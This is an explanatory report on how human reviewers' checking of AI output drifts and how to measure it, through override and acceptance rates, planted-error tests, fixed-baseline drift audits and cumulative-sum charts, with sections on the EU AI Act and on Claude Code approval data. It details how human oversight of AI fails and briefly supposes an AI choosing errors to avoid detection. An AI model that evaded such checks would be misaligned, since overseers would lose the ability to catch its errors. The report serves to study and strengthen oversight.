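| At the start | 100 | 70 | 9 | 79 | 30 |
| Better system | 20 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Worse reviewing | 100 | 15 | 9 | 24 | 85 |

Measuring the override rate more precisely would not help, because the office has one equation and three unknowns. The rate can also stay the same while oversight gets worse. If the catch rate fell to 15% while caseworkers began overriding 7.1% of correct recommendations, the override rate would still be 7.9%.

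Having an expert check the overrides does little to help a manager tell a better system from worse reviewing. With the better system, 14 of the 24 overrides are right (about 58%), compared with 15 of 24 (about 63%) with worse reviewing. The difference is tiny and misleading, because the careless office has the slightly better record on the cases it overrides.

The acceptances are far more informative. About 0.6% of accepted recommendations are wrong in the first case, with the better system, and 8.7% in the second, with worse reviewing. An expert who rechecked 100 randomly chosen acceptances would expect to find at most one error in the first case and about nine in the second. A log that keeps full details of overrides but only counts acceptances lacks the records needed for this check.

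### What time, difficulty and outcomes add

The office has to account for case difficulty first, because it affects every other measure. Suppose that 800 of the month's 1,000 claims are simple, with an AI error rate of 5%, and 200 are complicated, with an error rate of 30%. If caseworkers catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations in both groups, they override about 4.5% of simple claims and 21.7% of complicated ones, which gives the overall rate of 7.9%. If the next month brings 900 simple claims and 100 complicated ones, the overall rate drops to 6.2% even though caseworkers work the same way. Comparing rates within each group avoids mistaking this drop for drift. The office should define the groups in advance using facts about the claim, such as the number of employers, because a tired caseworker's own ratings of difficulty may drift too.

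Review time can be strong evidence that a caseworker did not read a file, but not that they did. If the income records take ten minutes to read and the claim was open for 42 seconds, the caseworker did not read them. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied. A claim that stays open for 15 minutes may mean that the caseworker read it carefully or was away from the desk. People also get faster with experience, so a falling average doesn't necessarily mean they are reading less. The difference in review time between simple and complicated claims is more informative. A caseworker who is reading will usually spend longer on a file with two employers and irregular hours, so if that difference shrinks, the caseworker is most likely not reading the extra pages.

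Outcomes are the most direct evidence, since they can show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose half of the errors that get through deprive someone of money, and one in five of those people wins an appeal. The office with the better system would then lose fewer than one appeal a month, and the office with worse reviewing would lose eight or nine. That difference is large, but it appears late, perhaps months after the decisions. Appeals also leave out people who give up and wrong grants, because nobody appeals against money they should not have received. The office would notice a rise in lost appeals but could not calculate the catch rate from them.

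### Approval records from real use

The largest published set of approval figures comes from software development. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, while acknowledging that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The formula shows that when dangerous commands are rare, the rejection rate alone can't distinguish careful users from careless ones. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a 3% rejection rate could come from users who reject every dangerous command and 2% of the safe ones, or from users who reject 3% of all commands at random and so approve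 nearly all the dangerous ones.

The contrast with plans shows that people still push back when using the same product, so they have not simply stopped disagreeing with it. But a developer may reject a correct plan because they would rather build the feature another way, and few people have such preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which it made the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14. Its better evidence for reflexive approval is a controlled trial with planted dangerous commands, because the right answer was known.

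The same post reports how users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without permission. Nearly all of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

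Standing permissions distort the record because the actions they allow produce no prompt and so aren't counted as approvals. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts and rejects three, a rejection rate of 3%. If a new rule covers 80 of the harmless ones, the developer sees 20 prompts and still rejects three. The rate rises to 15%, which makes the developer look more vigilant despite checking less. To get a usable acceptance rate, an organization must count the actions allowed by a standing rule along with those that someone approved.

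Unlike gradual inattention, a standing permission is something a person chose, so it has an author and could have a date. The user who creates one has the authority to do so but may not understand what it allows. To stop a run of annoying prompts, for example, a person may allow Python commands without realizing that Python can delete files. If each rule's author, date, scope and expiry were logged, an investigator could later ask the author about it, which would be especially useful if the software had explained the scope when the user approved the rule.

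Earlier Anthropic research suggests that experienced users don't necessarily pay less attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the company's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for beginners.

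Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. If that is right, a log of approvals alone would show a steep decline among people who had only changed their method, so interruptions belong in the log as well.

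That reading is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, because they also interrupt for other reasons. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% involved an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. Someone who lets the agent run for longer also has more chances to interrupt it. Among users of Anthropic's API, the share of agent actions with some form of human oversight was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on simple ones (87%).

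Anthropic's August post also includes outcome data. The company examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. Unlike the 97% figure, these rates give some evidence of how well the checking worked. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only two months, so it cannot show whether anyone's checking got worse.

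Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer, and there overriding is usually the easier choice. When a prescribing system warns a doctor about a drug interaction, the doctor can dismiss the warning with one click, but acting on it takes work. A lapse in attention therefore raises the override rate. A manager who had learned from the benefits office to watch for falling overrides would miss this.

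In a 2017 study of alert fatigue, Jessica Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a patient visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, as it should have if clinicians were simply getting used to them.

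That last result suggests that, at least for clinical reminders, the number of prompts and their repetitiveness matter more than how many months people have been receiving them. For each request, a log should therefore record how many others the reviewer had already handled in that session and whether it repeated an earlier one. Without those fields, an office whose vendor has doubled the number of prompts could mistake the effect for a decline in its staff's performance.

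The override figure most often quoted in Europe comes from Poland's scheme for sorting job seekers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported official data showing that advisors changed the algorithm's category in 0.58% of cases in the scheme's first year. This figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, though many people have treated it as proof, because the share of errors that advisors caught depends on how often the algorithm was wrong. Assuming advisors never overrode a correct category, they caught about 6% of the errors if the algorithm was wrong about 10% of people, but 58% if it was wrong about 1%. Reports that managers discouraged overrides make it much more believable that advisors missed most errors, but those reports come from research on how the offices worked, and a log of decisions would not have contained them.

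### What the law and draft standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, but these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, until a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses on the Act's list, such as benefits decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The text gives late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also lets vendors keep supplying a type of system that was on the market before the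 relevant date, without new obligations, as long as its design does not change.

Four articles bear on drift:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the vendor) | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risk and monitoring | In general, any record of the reviewer's decision, time or reasons |
| 14 | Provider | Enable overseers to override the system and to remain aware of automation bias | Any measurement of that bias |
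| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Comparison over longer periods |
| 26 | Deployer (the benefits office) | Assign competent overseers with training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Any test of whether the overseers still check |

Article 12 requires the log to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where it must record who verified the result (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The Act does not specify what data to record for other uses, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. A vendor could plausibly comply with a log of software events that contained nothing about the caseworker's 42 seconds.

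The wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* is also weaker than it first seems. The vendor must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it. A warning in the training materials might go some way toward meeting this requirement. The article does not require anyone to check whether overseers have come to over-rely on the system.

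The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a six-month minimum for organizations that use these systems to keep logs, and activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for vendors. An office that deletes entries after six months cannot compare its twelfth month with its first. Both articles also require a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an office can argue for keeping entries longer, but both defer to data protection law, which may require earlier deletion. Keeping monthly summaries by type of claim after deleting the entries would preserve the trend, but not the record of each decision.

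Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. CEN's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), went out for comment to Europe's national standards bodies on May 28, 2026. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning, so that an authority or the vendor can verify that it worked as approved. The definition does not cover how the reviewers were functioning. The draft's contents page has a heading for people involved in review under the section on remote biometric identification.

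The draft could still help in two ways. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a vendor could log that a caseworker confirmed a refusal without opening the income records. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft would also require keeping logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months.

The draft refers to a companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, as a final draft. By October 21, 2026, neither had become a harmonized standard, the kind that gives a company a presumption of compliance. On that date, the European Parliament's updated *AI Act* (2025) listed one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and described the rest as still in development.

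In their 2011 guidance on model risk, American bank regulators told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. This advice is useful when staff are paying attention, but it offers much less protection against drift, because a bank whose staff have stopped checking will have few overrides to examine.

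### Surveillance and gaming

A log detailed enough to show that the caseworker took 42 seconds and never opened the income records also documents that person's working day. Caseworkers may reasonably fear that a manager will use it to rank or blame them. The logging is also unfair in that the people watched most closely would be those with the least power over quotas and staffing. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but a notice that they will be subject to an AI system doesn't tell them that their own reading times will go into a report.

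Monthly tables ranking caseworkers by override rate would be mostly noise. If the true rate is 7.9%, a caseworker who handles 100 claims a month will override about eight on average, but anything from three to 13 would be unremarkable. A fall from eight to four could easily be luck. For the whole office, with 1,000 claims, the ordinary range is roughly 62 to 96, so a fall to 24 is unmistakable. The office can therefore detect drift from the pooled figure without identifying individual caseworkers.

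Attribution does need names, and this is where the conflict becomes real. An organization can replace caseworkers' names with codes in routine reports, keep the key with someone outside the management line, and write down in advance who may use it and for what, such as an appeal or a serious error. The names of managers who receive the reports and change the quotas can stay visible, because these managers are few and make those decisions in their official role. The problem remains, because in a team of four everyone will guess who caseworker 17 is, and an employer who controls the software can change the rules later. Giving a works council or union the right to inspect uses of the key would make the employer's commitment to the rules more credible.

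The other worry is that once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to meet it without doing what it was supposed to measure. If the office required everyone to keep an override rate near 8%, a caseworker who had stopped reading could comply by changing recommendations at random. In the earlier example with a flat 7.9% rate, caseworkers let through 85 errors per 1,000 claims and wrongly changed about 64 correct recommendations, so the target would have harmed people whom the AI system had treated properly. A minimum review time would lead caseworkers to leave files open on a second screen. Under Robodebt, staff had already adjusted their work to meet volume targets that their managers cared about.

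It is better to use these numbers only as a reason to look more closely, without setting targets for them. This is hard to keep to, because a manager who receives a chart every month will be tempted to praise the people at the top of it. Cheating takes more work when signals are combined. A caseworker can easily leave a file open to inflate the review time, but one who must also enter last month's earnings from the second employer has to find the figure, which is part of the check.

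Managers can also game the log, and more easily. They can count edits as acceptances, move difficult claims to another team, or create a standing permission that removes awkward cases from the denominator. This is harder to hide if the definitions have a date and an owner, and changing them requires a signature. Appeals are harder to manipulate because claimants and tribunals produce them, although an office can still discourage people from appealing. Measuring the catch rate itself requires someone to know which recommendations are wrong before the caseworker sees them.

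## Planting known errors to measure whether reviewers catch them

To test whether a reviewer catches errors, an organization can mix planted cases, whose recommendations it knows are wrong, with the reviewer's real cases. Suppose a quality officer at the benefits office adds 20 wrong refusals to the caseworkers' queues, and the caseworkers reject 14. Their catch rate on those cases is 70%, which the office could not have learned from the override rate in its ordinary log.

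Planted cases don't measure how often the AI system goes wrong, so the office still has to recheck a sample of accepted recommendations. It should also plant some correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100% on a test containing only errors.

### How to run a blind test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested 14 radiologists in an urban hospital's breast screening service by adding 100 old mammograms to the normal workload over nine months, 50 showing cancer and 50 showing none. The study did not concern AI, but the researchers had to solve the same practical problems as the benefits office.

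They needed realistic errors, because invented ones are likely to be too easy to catch. Some of their cancer cases were therefore ones that radiologists had missed, on scans taken a year or two before the diagnosis. The benefits office could reuse claims where an appeal or recheck had exposed an error, after changing the names and dates.

The planted scans also had to be indistinguishable from real ones. Each carried a fictitious name and number, and the researchers added them slowly enough that the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognizing a planted scan. A planted claim would need a plausible employer and case number and would have to arrive through the usual queue.

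The test must not affect anyone's treatment or income. The researchers kept the planted scans out of official reports, and a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal finding learned then that the case was a test. The office's software would have to stop a planted refusal from producing a letter or changing a payment.

For each planted case, the office records what it would log for a real case, plus the type of error, the right answer and the name of the person who approved the test. Afterwards it tells the caseworker the result, especially if they missed the error.

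Feedback to reviewers about the errors they miss should be accurate. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment in which people without medical training searched mammograms for cancers. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers. They then missed fewer than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A caseworker who hears only about misses might likewise start rejecting more claims, both valid and invalid.

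In the hospital, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the planting ended, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session where half the scans showed cancer. They missed 12%, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, but they doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. An office that tested its caseworkers in a training room, with errors in half the files, could likewise underestimate how many errors they miss in their regular work.

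### Airport X-ray screening

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planting known errors to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 called it a frequent suggestion for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Airports now use it on a large scale under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it.

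*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected items had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

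This is good evidence that planted cases measure something real, although it comes from one airport. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who detects 90% of projections will probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats. They consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners or for tracking performance over time, and an organization looking for drift mainly needs the latter.

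The scores at this airport rose over the four years, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. An organization could test for familiarity by adding new planted cases of matched difficulty each quarter. If reviewers catch far more of the old cases than the new ones, they probably recognize the old ones.

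### Why people miss rare errors

Airports add threats partly because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to Kunar and colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

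People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful object a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for a letter and were periodically asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, shorter sessions may help more than instructions to look harder.

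An office whose AI system improves may therefore see its catch rate fall even though its reviewers are as careful as before. The office may still be better off, because fewer errors get through in total. With Wolfe's figures, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if 500 were present, but only three if ten were present. The danger is that a manager will assume reviewers still catch the same share of errors, and will rely on them to catch a rare error that would do great harm.

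Participants in these experiments look for an object in a picture, whereas a caseworker compares dates and adds up earnings. The same effect seems likely in paperwork, but its size could be quite different, so the office has reason to measure its own catch rate.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic used a planted case to test people supervising its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

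The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed steady throughout the session.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. On its own, it would have let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers blocked only six of those. Adding these human reviewers would therefore have reduced the number missed to 110, assuming they behaved the same way with the check running. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish this kind of combined figure, the share of seeded flaws that neither AI monitors nor human reviewers identify. Publishing it would keep a company from citing human review as a second layer of protection when the reviewers add almost nothing.

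With more than 1,000 testers, the overall figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. Its relevance to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic designed the test, chose the commands and published the result to support a product change, and every command the testers missed made its automated check look better. Outside researchers should repeat the trial with developers working on their own projects.

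Another limit is that the trial planted only one command per person. The result would be about the same whether every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing or one tester in seven always noticed and the rest never did. The first case calls for a better prompt, and the second for better selection or training.

The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people, because nobody saw a dangerous command both early and late. Testers who approve prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth sooner, so part of the fall could come from who was in the later group. Fatigue is still a plausible cause. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research center, describes an airport study in which detection of projected threats began to fall after ten minutes of heavy work. Detection dropped by only about 2% at first, but it fell faster as the shift went on. Neither result measures drift over months,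 which would require testing the same group repeatedly.

### Physicians with a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarizes a trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether physicians notice when an AI system becomes less reliable. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had become worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

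Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by disagreeing with the AI. They answered correctly more than half of the time, yet most did not report that the system had deteriorated. Catching individual errors and noticing a trend thus seem to be separate abilities. A caseworker who corrects six bad refusals in a week might see them as six awkward claims, while a supervisor with figures for the whole office would see that the system had changed.

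The researchers also tried a common remedy, asking one group to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, but it did not improve performance. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The gap may be partly chance because there were so few participants, but the result gives organizations no reason to rely on this technique without testing it.

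The task involved a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The failure in the last block, mismatched sounds and images, was unusual and more abrupt than most real failures. A slow decline would presumably be harder to notice, but the trial did not test that. Neely recommends that organizations plant known errors, measure how many of them reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

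### How many planted cases are enough

A catch rate from a handful of planted cases is very imprecise. Let *c* be the share caught, *n* the number of planted cases, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs between the two values of:

[*c* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 catches in 20 cases, this gives 0.67 ± 0.19, or roughly 48% to 85%. The office could be missing half of its errors or about one in seven. More cases narrow the range slowly:

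| Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 90 | 63 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The calculation treats the cases as independent and similar in difficulty. If one inattentive caseworker handled most of them, the real uncertainty would be greater.

Suppose the office plants errors at about the rate airports use, adding 30 to its 1,000 monthly claims. A drop in the catch rate from 70% to 15% would be obvious within a month, because catches would fall from about 21 to four or five. A drop from 70% to 60% could take more than a year to distinguish from chance. The office can shorten that time by planting more errors, but each extra case takes up a caseworker's time and makes errors more common than in normal work. Deciding how to turn these counts into an alarm is part of a drift audit.

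Scores for individuals need much more data. At 30 planted cases a month, each of ten caseworkers would see about three, so collecting 20 on one person would take seven months. Buser and colleagues measured how well projection scores distinguish one screener from another, using a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier part of their data, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7.

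They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Cutting 100 tests to 20 makes *k* = 0.2, and reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.32. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in screeners' scores would then be noise. Real differences among the benefits office's staff might be larger or smaller, but it would be rash to discipline a caseworker over 20 planted claims.

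Even an airport can struggle to test each screener often enough to score them reliably. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the last half-year of their data, most screeners scored so highly that their scores differed little. Reaching 0.8 then took 324 tests per screener, and 82% of the screeners had taken fewer. They advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average score approaches 90%.

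### When the test differs from the work

A score on planted cases measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point about research done with AI, where an organization could plant a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in an analysis it had already verified. Reviewers might learn to find sign errors but miss a flawed assumption that nobody had considered. Adding errors found in random rechecks of accepted work helps, because reviewers missed those errors the first time. An AI system that chose its errors to avoid detection would be even harder to test for, and the paper's framework does not model one.

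Reviewers may also recognize the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those showing a bag or suitcase. A screener can pass such a test by spotting the software's mistakes, which doesn't help with finding a real gun. Reviewers could recognize a planted claim just as easily, from a case number out of sequence or an employer that had appeared in last month's test.

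Even realistic tests change behavior, because they make errors more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that people doing a letter-search task detected more of the real targets when planted ones were mixed in. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target planted most often, and it seemed to come from people expecting more targets rather than from the feedback. Planting wrong earnings might therefore make caseworkers better at checking earnings but not dates.

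The improvement can outlast the planted cases. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which screeners examined five sets of bags, with many prohibited items only in the fourth. They detected more in that set and remained better at detection in the fifth. This helps security but complicates measurement, because an office that plants errors for one week each quarter will measure its reviewers when they are unusually alert. If it plants a few every week, the extra alertness becomes part of normal work, and the score reflects the checking that claimants actually receive.

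Even when planted errors make reviewers more alert, organizations should keep their other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. They recommend continuing covert tests with real objects for this reason, and because projections do not test hand searches.

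### Consent and fair use

Blind testing only works if reviewers don't know which cases are planted, but the program itself can be public. Airport screeners know that projections are used to measure their performance. The radiologists gave written consent before their nine-month study began, and a hospital ethics board approved it. The benefits office could tell caseworkers and their representatives roughly how many cases it plants, who sees the results and what may follow from them. If it hid the program, the first caseworker to discover a fake claim would have good reason to distrust the office's other promises about monitoring.

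Staff care more about the consequences of the test than about the test itself. European Union rules require more training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. A small office could show each caseworker their own results and, as with override rates, give managers only the pooled figure.

Planted claims also affect claimants, although nobody can ask them all for permission. Reusing an old claim exposes personal information to another reader unless the office disguises it well. Checking planted claims takes time from real ones. At ten minutes each, 30 a month take five hours, and the office should add those hours to its staffing so that people waiting for a decision don't wait longer.

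## Drift audits against a fixed baseline

A drift audit compares how reviewers check an AI system's output today with how they checked it when someone approved the arrangement. The baseline is a dated, signed record of how much they checked at that time and how they did it.

At the benefits office, the baseline could fit on one page. On January 15, the head of claims signs a statement that caseworkers catch 70% of planted errors and open the income records in 90% of claims, and that about 3% of the recommendations they accept are wrong. The page also lists the conditions behind those figures, such as version 3.1 of the AI system, a target of ten minutes per claim, and 30 planted cases a month. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a similar template for documenting any method of supervising an AI system, with entries for the conditions that make the method workable,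 the ways it can fail, and how and when someone will review it. The conditions need recording because the method can stop working unnoticed when they change. For example, a self-driving car may be safe only if a passenger can take over, so it may no longer be safe when it carries only children.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people use figures collected over days or weeks to change the AI system, the task or the organization. Their example of systemic oversight is a designer who watches for a decline in the AI model. A drift audit looks for a similar decline in the people who check the model.

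### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Many monitoring systems compare the latest figure with a recent average. That works for a sudden change, but a slow decline drags the average down with it. Suppose the office's catch rate falls by two percentage points every month, and the office investigates whenever the rate is at least 15 points below its reference level. Ignoring chance variation, the two methods give:

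| | Catch rate | Average of previous three months | Gap | January baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 64% | 68% | 4 points | 70% | 6 points |
| September | 54% | 58% | 4 points | 70% | 16 points |
| December | 48% | 52% | 4 points | 70% | 22 points |

The office investigates in September if it uses the January baseline, but never if it uses the moving average, because the gap from that average stays at four points however far the catch rate falls. Using the moving average repeats the mistake of the people in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, who judged each step by the one they had accepted before.

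A fixed baseline can become outdated. If a new version of the AI system makes fewer but subtler errors, a catch rate of 70% may no longer be realistic. The office can then adopt a new baseline, as long as it keeps the old one on file and someone with authority signs the change and gives a reason. A manager who wants to replace 70% with 55% would have to sign a statement that missing 45% of errors is acceptable. With a moving average, the baseline would fall without anyone having to make that decision.

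A fixed baseline can still be a bad one. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* (Assareh and Mengersen, 2012) describes the usual procedure for monitoring surgery, in which analysts set the normal values from early data and assume that the process was sound at the time. If the caseworkers were already skipping the records in January, the baseline would include poor checking as normal, and the audit would show no drift as long as they stayed equally careless. The office therefore needs outside evidence that 70% is good enough, such as results from similar offices or an estimate of the harm done by the other 30%.

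### A running score for planted cases

Looking at each month's catch rate separately wastes information. One poor month with 30 planted cases is weak evidence of drift, and the next month's comparison ignores it. Frequent checks also produce false alarms, because even a team performing normally will eventually have a month that looks alarming by chance. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) traces the methods for handling these problems to quality control on armaments production lines in the Second World War.

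One such method is the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running score so that small pieces of evidence add up. Its ability to detect small, persistent changes is one reason for its popularity in medicine, according to *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*. To use it, the benefits office first chooses a catch rate it finds acceptable, here 70%, and one it finds unacceptable, here 40%. After each planted case, it changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one:

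- For a miss, it adds ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69.
- For a catch, it subtracts 0.56, because ln(0.40/0.70) = −0.56.

The score never goes below zero, and the office raises an alarm when it reaches 4. Six misses in a row from zero are enough, since they bring the score to 4.14. A more typical path to an alarm includes some catches:

| Planted case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
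| Result | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Score | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.89 | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 4.40 |

The floor at zero prevents good past work from hiding a later decline. Without it, 50 cases at a catch rate of 70% would bring the score to about −9 on average. If the rate then dropped to 40%, the score would take almost 50 more cases to return to zero.

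If the catch rate falls from 70% to 40% when the score is at zero, the alarm comes after an average of about 19 planted cases. At 30 a month, that is less than three weeks. If the catch rate stays at 70%, chance alone will still cause an alarm about once every 500 cases, or every 17 months. These intervals vary so much that the office has roughly an even chance of a false alarm in its first year. Changing the alarm level trades one problem for the other:

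| Alarm level | Average delay after a full drop | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 cases | 160 cases (5 months) |
| 4 | 19 cases | 500 cases (17 months) |
| 5 | 24 cases | 1,400 cases (nearly 4 years) |

These averages assume that the cases are independent and equally difficult. On these figures, level 5 seems the better choice for this office. With 1,000 claims a month and 100 wrong recommendations, a drop in the share caught from 70% to 40% lets through 30 extra errors a month, or about one a day. Waiting five more days therefore lets through about five more errors, while a false alarm could occupy a quality officer for a week. Where a single missed error could kill someone, an organization would want the lower level and would have to accept more false alarms.

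Drift rarely happens as a full drop in a single day. If the catch rate settled at 55%, halfway between the two chosen values, the score would hardly tend to rise, and the alarm would take about 50 cases on average to sound. The office could make the chart more sensitive to small declines by choosing an unacceptable rate closer to 70%, but it would then have to accept more false alarms or a longer wait after a large drop.

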